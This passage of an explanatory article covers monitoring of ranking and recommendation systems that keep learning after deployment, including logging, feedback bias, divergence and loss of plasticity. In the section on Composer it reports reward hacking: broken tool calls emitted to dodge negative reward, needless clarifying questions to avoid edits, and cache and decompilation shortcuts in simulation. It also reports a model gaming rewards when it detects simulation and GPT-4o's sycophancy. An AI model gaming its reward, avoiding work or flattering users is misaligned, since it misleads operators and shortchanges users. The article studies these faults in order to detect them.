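# Detecting harmful drift in ranking systems that keep learning after deployment

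## How a ranking system learns while it is in use

A ranking system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, such as the stories on a news page, the next video, related products, adverts, or the candidates on a recruiter's list. Engineers usually build one by fitting a model to records of what people clicked, watched or bought. Many operators then keep the model unchanged until they retrain it. Others let it keep learning while people use it, so that this morning's clicks change this afternoon's rankings. A system that chooses what to show and learns from the responses is a ranking agent.

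Continuous learning is attractive because news goes stale in hours and tastes shift. But it also means that the system running today differs from the one tested last week. The operator has to tell useful adaptation from harmful change, often without a single release that marks when the harm began.

### One visitor, one cycle

MSN, Microsoft's news portal, is an old but unusually well documented case. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how its homepage came to choose stories for tens of millions of users by learning from clicks. MSN's settings from that time are outdated, but the same learning loop is still in use. *CS3* (2026), a paper on recommendation models, describes the same sequence of showing items, waiting for responses, training, and copying the new parameters to the live servers, and calls it widely adopted in industry.

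When a visitor opens the page, the system has some facts about her, called the context. These include her location and, if she has logged in, her age and the topics she has clicked before. The policy, a rule that turns a context into a choice or into probabilities over choices, fills the top slot from a few tens of articles picked by editors. With probability 0.67 it takes the article that the current model scores highest for this visitor, and with probability 0.33 it draws one from the whole list at random. The random draws are called exploration, and without them the system would collect no evidence about the articles it had already scored low. If the list holds 20 articles, each has a 1.65% chance (0.33/20) of being chosen by the random draw, which brings the top-scoring article's total chance to 68.65%. At the moment of choosing, the system logs the context, the chosen article and the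 probability of that choice, called its propensity.

The system then waits ten minutes to see whether the reader clicks. The reward, the number that training is meant to increase, is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. Every article gets the same wait because clickbait gets its clicks quickly, and a learner that used each click as it arrived would overrate clickbait for a while. The completed record goes to the learner, which adjusts the model's weights, and the servers fetch a new model every five minutes. Her click can therefore start to affect other people's pages within roughly a quarter of an hour. At a thousand requests a second, the servers handle 300,000 page views between one model and the next.

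The favourite appears about 42 times as often as any other article, so raw click counts would mostly reflect what the model already favoured. The simplest correction divides each reward by the article's propensity, which is its chance of appearing. A click on a story with a 1.65% chance of appearing then counts as about 61 clicks, and a click on the favourite counts as about 1.5.

MSN's learner is a contextual bandit, which means it makes one choice in each situation and observes the reward of that choice only. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked a story it left out. It also treats each visit as a separate problem, so it doesn't account for how today's choice may affect who comes back tomorrow or what mood they are in.

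Full reinforcement learning drops that last assumption. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, describes the standard form, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In a video service, the state might be the genre a viewer is watching, which a recommendation can change. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected long-run reward, commonly r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight.

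This difference can change which story the system shows. Suppose a lurid story is certain to earn a click, after which the reader leaves, while a sober report has a 0.6 chance of a click and keeps her for two more pages, each with the same chance. The bandit compares 1 with 0.6 and shows the lurid story. With γ at 0.9, full reinforcement learning compares 1 with 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), which is about 1.63, and shows the report. Operators often choose a bandit anyway. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, chose one for product pages at the retailer Target because full reinforcement learning is complex and needs a great deal of data. A bandit's reward leaves out slow effects, so somebody has to monitor them separately. At MSN, for example, clicks on one section of the page rose by more than 25% over two weeks, and the team also checked that visits per user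 and session length had not fallen.

### How often the policy changes

Target's agent chooses seven of eighteen recommendation panels and decides their order. It explores by adding a bonus to each panel's predicted click rate, not by choosing at random. The bonus shrinks as evidence about that panel accumulates. Target retrains the agent daily.

Large recommenders now update much faster. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that chooses the next track for Yandex Music listeners on smart speakers. Half of all listening events change the live model's weights within 45 minutes, and 99% do so within an hour. Much of that delay comes from a 15-minute window in which the system groups plays and skips into sessions. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Yandex model that also keeps learning from recent interactions while it serves listeners. Sona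 learns from live behaviour but, unlike a bandit, does not maximise a reward in the strict sense. It learns to predict the next track and to imitate the scores of a larger "teacher" model.

The closest case to reinforcement learning proper at scale is advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million users. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on estimated advertising revenue and push new parameters to the servers "in real time", though they don't state the interval. Much of the exploration happens without users seeing it. A separate model estimates what extra candidate adverts would have earned, because random choices on live traffic can noticeably reduce performance.

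Some of the best accounts of live learning come from systems that don't rank anything. The company Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model proposes a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from users in a similar way, as described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Oralytics, a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth, learned much more slowly. It used a form of contextual bandit, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). The main trial had 70 participants for 70 days each. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the algorithm was updated every Sunday on all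 the data so far.

The last column below counts how many versions each schedule would produce in a two-week test if it never slipped.

| System | New version | Versions in two weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN homepage (2016) | every 5 minutes | 4,032 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Sona, Yandex Music | every 10 minutes | 2,016 | *Sona Technical Report* |
| Cursor Tab | every 1.5 to 2 hours | 168 to 224 | Jain |
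| Cursor Composer | as often as every 5 hours | up to 67 | Jackson and colleagues |
| Target product pages | daily | 14 | Rath and colleagues |
| Oralytics | weekly | 2 | *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* |

Two weeks is a realistic length for a test. MSN's experiment ran that long, and Target's ran nearly as long. But in two weeks, a system like MSN's goes through about four thousand policies, each used for no more than five minutes, so the test measures the average performance of the learning process rather than that of any single policy. With weekly updates, people have time to read the results before the next update, but when updates come every five or ten minutes, only automatic checks can keep up.

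### When change becomes harm

Most change in a ranking agent is intended. During Target's test, as the policy gathered clicks, it showed the panel of best-selling new arrivals at the top of the page less often and "Users also Viewed" more often, which was not a fault. Harmful drift is change over time, in the agent or its surroundings, that pushes an outcome people care about past a limit set in advance. For example, an operator might decide that readers should hide no more than 5 of every 1,000 stories shown. A rise from 4 to 6 would then be harmful drift, even if clicks rose 10% in the same week. The limit has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who sets it afterwards can choose one that the results have not passed.

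Such drift has three sources, which call for different responses. First, the world may change. At MSN, breaking news shifted many readers' interests at once, and further learning usually corrects for this kind of change. Second, the agent may learn something unwanted from accurate data. Clickbait is the familiar example, and Composer also learned to collect reward without doing better work. Further learning tends to make this problem worse, so the operator must change the reward or stop the updates. Third, the data pipeline may break, so that the records reaching the learner no longer describe what happened. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story into the top slot. A faulty log then pairs the locked story with the probability that the policy gave to a different story, and the agent trains on a choice it never made. All three could happen on a big news night, when interests shift, lurid headlines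 draw quick clicks and editors lock stories.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Suppose phone readers click sport 6% of the time and politics 3%, while desktop readers click politics 5% and sport 2%. The policy therefore shows sport on phones and politics on desktops. One evening the share of phone readers doubles from 40% to 80%. Any alarm on the mix of visitors would go off, but the policy still shows each group the topic it clicks more often, and the overall click rate rises from 5.4% to 5.8%.

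Suppose article A has a true click rate of 4% and article B has one of 5%. A faulty script in one browser, which 2% of readers use, reports a click whenever A appears. A's recorded rate becomes 0.98 × 4% + 2%, or 5.92%. The learner then moves A, the worse article, to the top for all readers, including the 98% who don't use that browser.

Agarwal and colleagues measured something similar by deliberately damaging a day of MSN's records. They trained a policy on the damaged data and compared its estimated performance in training with its performance on intact test data. With correct records, the two figures agreed to within 5%. When the browsing history was blanked in 20% of the training records, they differed by a factor of 1.2. When the chosen article was overridden in only 10%, as happens when an editor locks a story in place, they differed by a factor of 3.0. The propensity correction probably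 explains much of the gap. A locked story is certain to appear, so a click on it should count once, but if the log gives its probability as the 1.65% from the earlier example, the click counts 61 times. These faults were simulated on one site's data, and the factors will differ elsewhere.

### Whether a deployed agent should learn at all

An operator could avoid part of this by training the agent, testing it and then freezing its policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this is usually a mistake. They name four sources of change after deployment. The agent's choices affect the situations it faces later, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like. Conditions outside its control shift with seasons, markets and regulations.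 Its goals change when a company's priorities or safety rules change. The agent also encounters situations that were absent from its training, including rare ones with serious consequences.

The argument is that the real world is too large for any policy the agent could reach to be the best one in every situation. An agent that stops learning while a reward signal is still arriving therefore gives up improvements it could have made. This doesn't apply where a best policy is within reach, as with a program that has solved checkers. It also applies only if the deployment has a reward signal that can be trusted, since a degrading sensor may corrupt what the agent learns.

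For rankers, nearly everything depends on the feedback being reliable. Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates as reliable feedback. These rates reliably record clicks, but when an agent drifts, they may not reliably measure what readers or the operator care about. An agent that is "best" by its reward may also breach a limit on something else.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that only a fixed policy can be tested thoroughly, because testers can try it on every case they can think of, list its failures and put bounds on its performance before anyone depends on it. They answer that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. They are right that test results go out of date, and in MSN's data a policy without updates performed worse by the next day. But this doesn't show that a learning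 policy is safer, because its updates change the policy that was tested, so its test results go out of date too.

Their case against human-triggered retraining also seems weaker for rankers than for, say, a robot on another planet. Having a person or a test suite check each update delays its release, but it is also the last chance to catch a bad update before it reaches the public. An agent can learn continuously while users receive only tested versions. Cursor's engineers, for example, run each new Composer checkpoint through a set of evaluations before release and still manage several releases a day.

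Two of their case studies are live commercial systems, and neither ranks content. Cursor Tab's reward shows how much an operator can build into one number. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it beats showing nothing only when p exceeds 0.25. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the volume of requests was equal, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from interrupting users with fewer suggestions they didn't want.

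That is a real improvement, but the comparison is between a new model and an old one, so it doesn't show how the new model would have performed if its learning had been switched off on release day. Behdin and colleagues attribute Tab's two-hour cycle partly to its training method, which needs data from the current version of the policy, so each update makes the previous data stale. The cycle's length therefore doesn't show that programmers' habits change every two hours.

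*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft deployed a matcher that learned from live outcomes in 2021, after switchback experiments, which alternate policies in the same market. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next, which makes this the clearest example of an agent altering its own surroundings. The system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and improved pickup times, so riders were no worse off on that measure. These results do not show how much of the benefit came from continued learning and how much from a better matching method. To separate the two, an operator would have to run a frozen copy of the same policy beside the learning one, on randomly chosen users or periods, and compare harms as well as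 rewards.

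## What goes wrong, and the sign each fault leaves

Comparing the learning agent with a frozen copy of its policy, run on randomly chosen users, can show that the agent has become worse but not why, and the repair depends on the cause. A lower learning rate may steady an unstable model, but it won't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. Each fault also tends to appear first in a particular measurement, often one other than the reward.

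### Missing and late feedback

A ranking agent gets feedback only on what it shows, a limitation known as partial feedback. Suppose story A has a true click rate of 4% and story B has one of 5%. B gets at most one click in its first 50 showings, which would happen to about 28% of stories with its click rate. The agent now estimates B's click rate at 2% or less and shows A instead. If the agent never explores, it never shows B again, so it can't correct the estimate. Readers then click 4 times in 100 visits instead of 5 for as long as both stories are available.

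The usual check, comparing predicted clicks with actual ones, misses this error because the agent predicts 4% for A and gets 4%. Clicks hold steady too. The first sign is that B's propensity drops to zero and its estimated click rate stops changing. With MSN's settings, B would keep its 1.65% chance of appearing, which would give it about 4,950 showings and 250 clicks before the next model arrived, easily enough to correct the estimate.

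Exploring very rarely is nearly as bad as not exploring at all. Agarwal and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of estimates made from logged choices. The interval widens in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest propensity, so cutting that propensity from 1.65% to 0.0165% makes the interval ten times wider on the same traffic. They also report that the systems their learner replaced at MSN and at Complex, a media site, did not explore and so could not evaluate the stories they left out. At Complex, the exploring learner beat the editors' ranking by 7% to 112%, depending on the day. Some of that gain must come from personalisation, though, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of exploration.

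Late feedback causes a related error, delay bias. Suppose a clickbait story has a click rate of 6%, and 95% of its clicks come within two minutes. A long report has a click rate of 8%, but only half of its clicks come that quickly. An agent that stops counting clicks after two minutes records a rate of 5.7% for the clickbait and 4% for the report, so it promotes the clickbait. When the clickbait replaces the report, the agent's recorded reward rises from 4% to 5.7%, while the actual click rate falls from 8% to 6%.

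MSN's ten-minute wait guards against this. To estimate the damage without it, Agarwal and colleagues altered MSN's records again, moving the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the other records, as if the system had passed those clicks on at once. Later records can then override what the system learned from those clicks about the articles' popularity. The training estimate came out too high by a factor of 1.3, or 1.7 with a constant learning rate, which gives recent records more weight.

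An operator can check for delay bias by computing each item's click rate on the same set of showings after two minutes, ten minutes and an hour. If the items change order, the wait is too short. But a longer wait delays every update, and no practical wait is long enough to register a reader who gives up on the site next month.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

An agent may raise its reward without doing what the operator wanted, even when the records are complete and arrive on time. Engineers call this reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two live cases from Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

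Composer works by calling tools, such as commands that read a file or run a program. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Training could produce this habit without rewarding broken calls, because making low-scoring responses less likely makes other responses more likely, including those that never receive a score.

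Suppose Composer gets 900 easy tasks, of which it completes 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which it completes 30%. A success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, so the average reward is 0.68. If Composer breaks the tool call on every hard task, those 100 examples are discarded from training and the average rises to 0.80, although the number of completed tasks falls from 840 to 810. The sign in the logs is the number of discarded examples, which rises from 0 to 100 in every 1,000.

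Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the trick. They fixed it by counting broken calls as failures. In the invented example, the trick would then bring the average down to 0.62, below the 0.68 for honest attempts.

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to a user's code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This is desirable when a request is ambiguous. Cursor Tab's reward also favours holding back, but only when a user will probably reject the suggestion. A quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the agent edited anything. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

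Ranking systems can have similar flaws that an agent can exploit. If a pipeline drops every session that ends in an error, causing errors doesn't lower the agent's reward. If the reward is clicks per story shown, an agent that controls the length of the list can raise its reward by showing fewer stories to readers who rarely click.

### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted cheat amounts to a bug report. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, gives this some support in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks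 to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes that difference between training and use.

However, the argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: "If our reward truly captures what users want". The reward failed to do this in both of their cases. In the first, broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but the pipeline discarded those examples. In the second, users who got a needless question had no edit to reject. The engineers found this second problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they still had to change the reward by hand.

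In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started flattering them. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this was one of several changes that had looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model sycophantic. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before the launch, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, but OpenAI released it after positive results from A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users.

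This update was a single release rather than continuous learning, but the feedback came from real users, who rewarded the fault. Users eventually exposed it by complaining after the launch, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Developers also sometimes catch cheating in a simulator. While training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor deleted features from working programs and had the model rebuild them. The model once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools, without help from users. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks points out another advantage of simulators, which is that they can run one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a live user supplies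 only one attempt and has a bad experience if it goes wrong.

Live users help most when they can recognise a failure and their reaction reaches someone who can act on it. Programmers are well placed to notice failures, because code that doesn't run is hard to miss. A reader who clicks a lurid headline can't know what better story she would have seen instead, and the log records her click as a success. Cursor's argument is therefore much weaker for rankers than for coding agents.

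Even good outcome measures need a second measure to check them against. In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If the persistence measure is a share of the edits made, a model that avoided risky edits would also raise it, so an operator should count the edits too.

### Training that diverges

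The faults so far arise when a learner that works properly is given bad information, but the learner itself can also fail. The fastest such failure is divergence, in which training makes the model's errors grow instead of shrink. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened repeatedly to YouTube's video-ranking models, which train on data in roughly the order it arrives.

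Training moves each weight in small steps that should reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Where the loss curves steeply, a step can overshoot the lowest point and land higher on the other side. The simplest case is a loss of ½αw², where w is the weight's distance from its best value and α is the curvature. One step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηα, so training is stable only when η is below 2/α. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so w shrinks toward zero. If new data raise the curvature to 25, the multiplier becomes −1.25, and after 20 steps w is 87 times as large.

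Tang and colleagues think rankers are especially prone to this because their hundreds or thousands of input features keep shifting, and keeping up requires a high learning rate. YouTube's models also predict several outcomes through shared layers, so a bad prediction of one outcome can disturb predictions of the others.

In a brief divergence, the loss jumps and then recovers, and the model usually ends up about as good as one that never diverged. After a full divergence, the model doesn't recover. Its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example (a clicked video, say) above a negative one, drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. In one run that Tang and colleagues examined closely, the model was healthy at step 198,700, slightly worse at step 198,800 and useless by step 198,900, so a check every thousand steps could easily have missed the whole decline.

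At the middle point, the fall in AUC was easy to overlook, but the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each correction, had grown sharply after a long steady period. By the end, the gradient was tiny because the units in that layer hardly responded to training anymore, so a small gradient does not prove that a model is healthy.

The usual measure of gradient size, the square root of the sum of squares, can also rise only slightly when a single gradient jumps. In a layer of 10,000 weights that each have a gradient of 1, the measure is 100. If one gradient jumps to 50, the measure rises only to about 112. Tang and colleagues developed Clippy, which instead finds the largest change to any single weight, relative to that weight's size, and scales down the layer's update if that change is too big. In tests on YouTube data, models of all three sizes diverged without Clippy, while models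 with Clippy stayed stable at twice the original learning rate.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A ranking system can also slowly forget what it learned earlier. Training on new records changes weights that stored older patterns, so a news ranker that goes a year without an election may handle the next election night badly. The daily reward doesn't show the problem until the old pattern returns, but an operator can detect it earlier by keeping a fixed set of old records and scoring each new policy on them.

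Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose profiling recommenders by how well they retain past patterns and how quickly they adapt to new ones. Their preliminary results, from testing three types of algorithm on Goodreads book data, suggest that the profile depends on the technique and that the two abilities may trade off. Some forgetting is useful because readers' tastes may have changed permanently, so a lower score on old records is a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

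The opposite problem is a learner that stops adapting. The simplest case is a learner that gives every record equal weight. If a click rate changes after a day of steady traffic, such a learner needs another full day to move its estimate halfway to the new rate. MSN's team reset the learning rate daily for this reason. There, a policy trained on one day and then left alone got 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day, and 46% on the third.

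Neural networks can gradually lose some of their ability to learn new tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of image tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, or worse, at every learning rate tried, even though the tasks had not become harder. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is a decline on tasks the network has already learned.

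Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the floor's friction held constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. Performance can decline even in a stable environment because an agent's changing behaviour keeps altering the data it learns from, as a ranker's does.

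*SingularClip* (2026) describes three mechanisms. Some units become dormant: they respond to almost no input, so they receive almost no gradient and stop learning. Optimisers that keep running averages of past gradients continue to push weights in directions that suited older data. In networks with normalisation layers, larger weights reduce the effect of each step, so if the weights grow fourfold, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. Dohare and colleagues tested a remedy that restarts a tiny share of little-used units at random during training, and it preserved the networks' ability to learn.

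The evidence on recommenders is thinner. *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits* (Su, Dai and Zhang, 2025) tested neural-network bandits offline on recommendation datasets. When the user data was disturbed every 200 rounds, total regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best item, grew almost linearly instead of slowing down. That alone proves little, because repeated disturbances would increase even a new network's regret. Restarting little-used units cut total regret by up to 12.82% over 10,000 rounds, which is better evidence.

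Loss of plasticity also depends on how abruptly the data changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on images of digits with random labels and repeatedly changed the labels. When the labels changed all at once, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When each set of labels blended into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Readers' tastes mostly change gradually, so experiments with sudden changes may overstate the risk to rankers, although breaking news is sudden. Gradual change doesn't fully protect a model, though. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that language models lost plasticity even when the data distribution never changed, although larger models lost it later.

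Common warning signs for this fault, such as the share of dormant units and effective rank, are unreliable. In an image test in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a network trained with a method designed to restart dormant units ended with 62.3% of its units dormant, against 50.0% in a network without it. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in a network's internal representation. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that it can be high in a network that can't learn a new task at all. Their example network has an effective rank of 98 with 100 kinds of input, but its representation doesn't capture a difference that the new task depends on. The gradient is zero, so no learning rate helps. A sufficiently wide network with new random weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one step.

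Measuring learning directly is safer. Wang and colleagues measure the fraction of the loss that a given number of training steps removes, so a fall from 0.200 to 0.190 is a 5% gain. An operator can also train a copy of the live model and a new model on the same recent data, then test both on later data. If the new model does better, the old one has probably lost plasticity. When Dohare and colleagues made a similar comparison on 100 classes of images, the network trained in stages ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Training a large ranker from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose a predictor that needs less, based on the strength and consistency of the gradient. It ranked saved models well on two standard test problems, but neither involved ranking items for users.

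### Which faults the reward reveals

An alarm for falling reward would quickly catch a model that has diverged, but would be late to catch one that forgets or can no longer adapt. It would miss the flattering chatbot, the clickbait favoured when the system waits only briefly to measure reward, and both Composer tricks, because they can all raise the recorded reward, as false clicks can. Anyone who monitors only that reward could therefore mistake some of the worst faults for progress.

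| Fault | First measurable sign | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partial feedback | Some items' propensities approach zero and their estimates stop changing | Level, but lower than it could be |
| Delay bias | Items change order when the operator recomputes click rates after a longer wait | Rises |
| Failures left out of training | More discarded examples or invalid actions | Rises |
| Avoiding risky actions | Fewer edits, or fewer items shown | Rises |
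| Flattering users | Testers object while user ratings improve | Rises |
| Divergence | A sudden jump in the gradient, then in the loss | Falls sharply once the model is live |
| Forgetting | Worse results on a fixed set of old records | Level until the old pattern returns, then falls |
| Loss of plasticity | A new model learns more from the same recent data | Level at first, then falls slowly as conditions change |

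## What to record and what to measure

Operators can see most of these warning signs only if the system saved the relevant data when it made each choice. They cannot recover propensities, discarded examples or late clicks from daily click totals.

### The record of each choice

For each choice, the log should include the context, the items the agent could have shown, the item it chose, the probability with which it chose that item (the propensity), the version of the policy and the random seed. The seed is a number that starts the software's random draws, so reusing it reproduces the same draws. Propensities let an operator estimate how a different policy would have done, but existing methods become severely biased if the logged policy never chose at random, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026). An agent like Target's, which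 explores without random draws, would log a propensity of 1 for every choice.

The system must log a copy of the context. If it stores only a link to a reader's profile, another program may update the profile before the learner reads it. The log must also separate the information available before a choice from the choice itself. When Agarwal and colleagues added to MSN's training data a feature that marked the chosen article, the estimates from training and test data differed by a factor of 8.7, the largest gap of any fault they simulated. The model presumably relied on the mark, which doesn't exist until after the choice.

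An editor's override can reverse the ranking of two stories. Suppose readers click story A 5% of the time and story B 4%, and the policy shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. An editor then locks B into the slot for 2,000 of 10,000 visits. The log records B as the choice on those visits but keeps the probability of whichever story the policy had picked.

| Logged visits | Clicks | Propensity | Clicks after correction |
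|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen by the agent: 7,200 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
| B, chosen by the agent: 800 | 32 | 0.1 | 320 |
| B, locked when the agent had picked A: 1,800 | 72 | 0.9 | 80 |
| B, locked when the agent had picked B: 200 | 8 | 0.1 | 80 |

Dividing the corrected clicks by 10,000 visits gives a rate of 4.0% for A and 4.8% for B, so the learner prefers the worse story. Logging the agent's choice and the displayed story in separate fields fixes this, because the learner can then leave out the locked visits. The other 8,000 visits give the true rates of 5% for A and 4% for B.

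### Waiting for the click and replaying the day

A click arrives after the choice, often through a separate system, so the records of the choice and the click need a shared key. MSN counted a missing click as 0 after a ten-minute wait. The log should still include a click that arrives later, but as a new entry with its own timestamp. If the click replaces the 0, the log no longer matches the data that the learner used.

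*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how data was lost in HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity. Step counts sometimes arrived too late for the algorithm, which used estimates instead. The system didn't save the estimates separately, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers couldn't reconstruct the data the algorithm had used to make those decisions.

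With complete records, engineers can replay a past day and get the same policies and choices. MSN's system derived the seed for each random draw from the visit's key, stored every policy under its own ID, and recorded the order in which the learner processed events. Engineers could then rerun the learning offline and look for where it first differed from the live run, which sometimes led them to dropped data.

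Replay also helped them trace a poorly performing model to a bug in the learning software, which they found after ruling out their own components. They had started the model from an earlier one trained on too narrow a range of data, which caused the software to reset the limits on the model's predictions to values that didn't fit the actual rewards. Without replay, they could easily have mistaken the poor results for a change in readers' tastes.

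Agarwal and colleagues had not tested full replay with the learner running on several machines, a setup that a large recommender may need. The method has worked in small health trials. For Oralytics and for MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use, researchers recomputed the model's parameters after each update and matched them to the logs. During the MiWaves pilot, developers fixed a bug that made the algorithm use the wrong time of day, and they gave the corrected code a new version number. Because code can change during a deployment, the log needs to include the code version as well as the policy version.

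### Why the reward is a poor measure of health

Faults such as delay bias can raise the recorded reward, so a rise is weak evidence that the agent is healthy. Suppose one week in ten is harmful, and the reward rises in 95% of good weeks and 90% of harmful ones. A week in which the reward rises then has a 9.5% chance of being harmful, barely below the original 10%. But if hides exceed their limit in 5% of good weeks and 60% of harmful ones, a week in which they exceed it has a 57% chance of being harmful.

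An operator therefore needs measurements at several points between the incoming data and the people affected.

| Layer | Examples | What it catches first | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing values, number of distinct values | Broken data pipelines | People responding differently to the same items |
| Agent's behaviour | Variety of items, share going to the top items, distance from a dated policy | Narrowing choices and avoidance of risky actions | Whether the change helps or harms anyone |
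| Guardrail metrics | Complaints, hides, returns, survey answers | Harm that people notice and report | Harm that people don't notice or don't report |
| Outcomes for separate groups | Hides or survey answers by age, language or region | Harm to a minority that the average hides | Harm to groups that nobody thought to define |

The evidence for monitoring methods in general is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested the monitoring in production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, included only five that monitored reinforcement learning and one that monitored user engagement.

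### Input data

*Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that Outbrain, an online recommendation and advertising company, built for the data its models learn from. For each feature, the monitor tracks coverage (the share of records that contain a value), cardinality (the number of distinct values) and how well the feature predicts the outcome. It estimates cardinality instead of counting exactly, and limits how many combinations of features it tests. Each copy therefore needs only two processor threads and less than 1 GB of memory, even with millions of records a minute. It raises an alert when a measurement differs too much from its value a set time earlier.

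In one case, an important feature went missing for a while. Its coverage and predictive score dropped, and damage to the model became detectable after a slight delay. The score later returned to normal but varied more than before, which suggested that the process producing the feature had also changed. Škrlj and colleagues don't report how many faults Drifter missed or how many of its alerts were false, so this case doesn't establish how reliable Drifter is.

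Even a perfect input monitor would miss some important changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, where the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, from concept drift, where the distribution of outcomes for given inputs P(Y | X) changes. If a scandal puts phone readers off sport, clicks on sport may collapse while the share of phone readers stays the same and every feature looks normal.

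### The agent's behaviour

Two numbers give a useful summary of which items the agent shows. One is normalised entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its showings. If item i gets a share pᵢ of the showings and there are N items, then

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln N

This measure is 1 when every item gets an equal share and 0 when one item gets everything. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) uses the same formula to measure whether a few topics dominate the news.

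The other number measures how far the policy has moved since a saved version with a known date. If that version gave item i a share qᵢ, the total variation distance is

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

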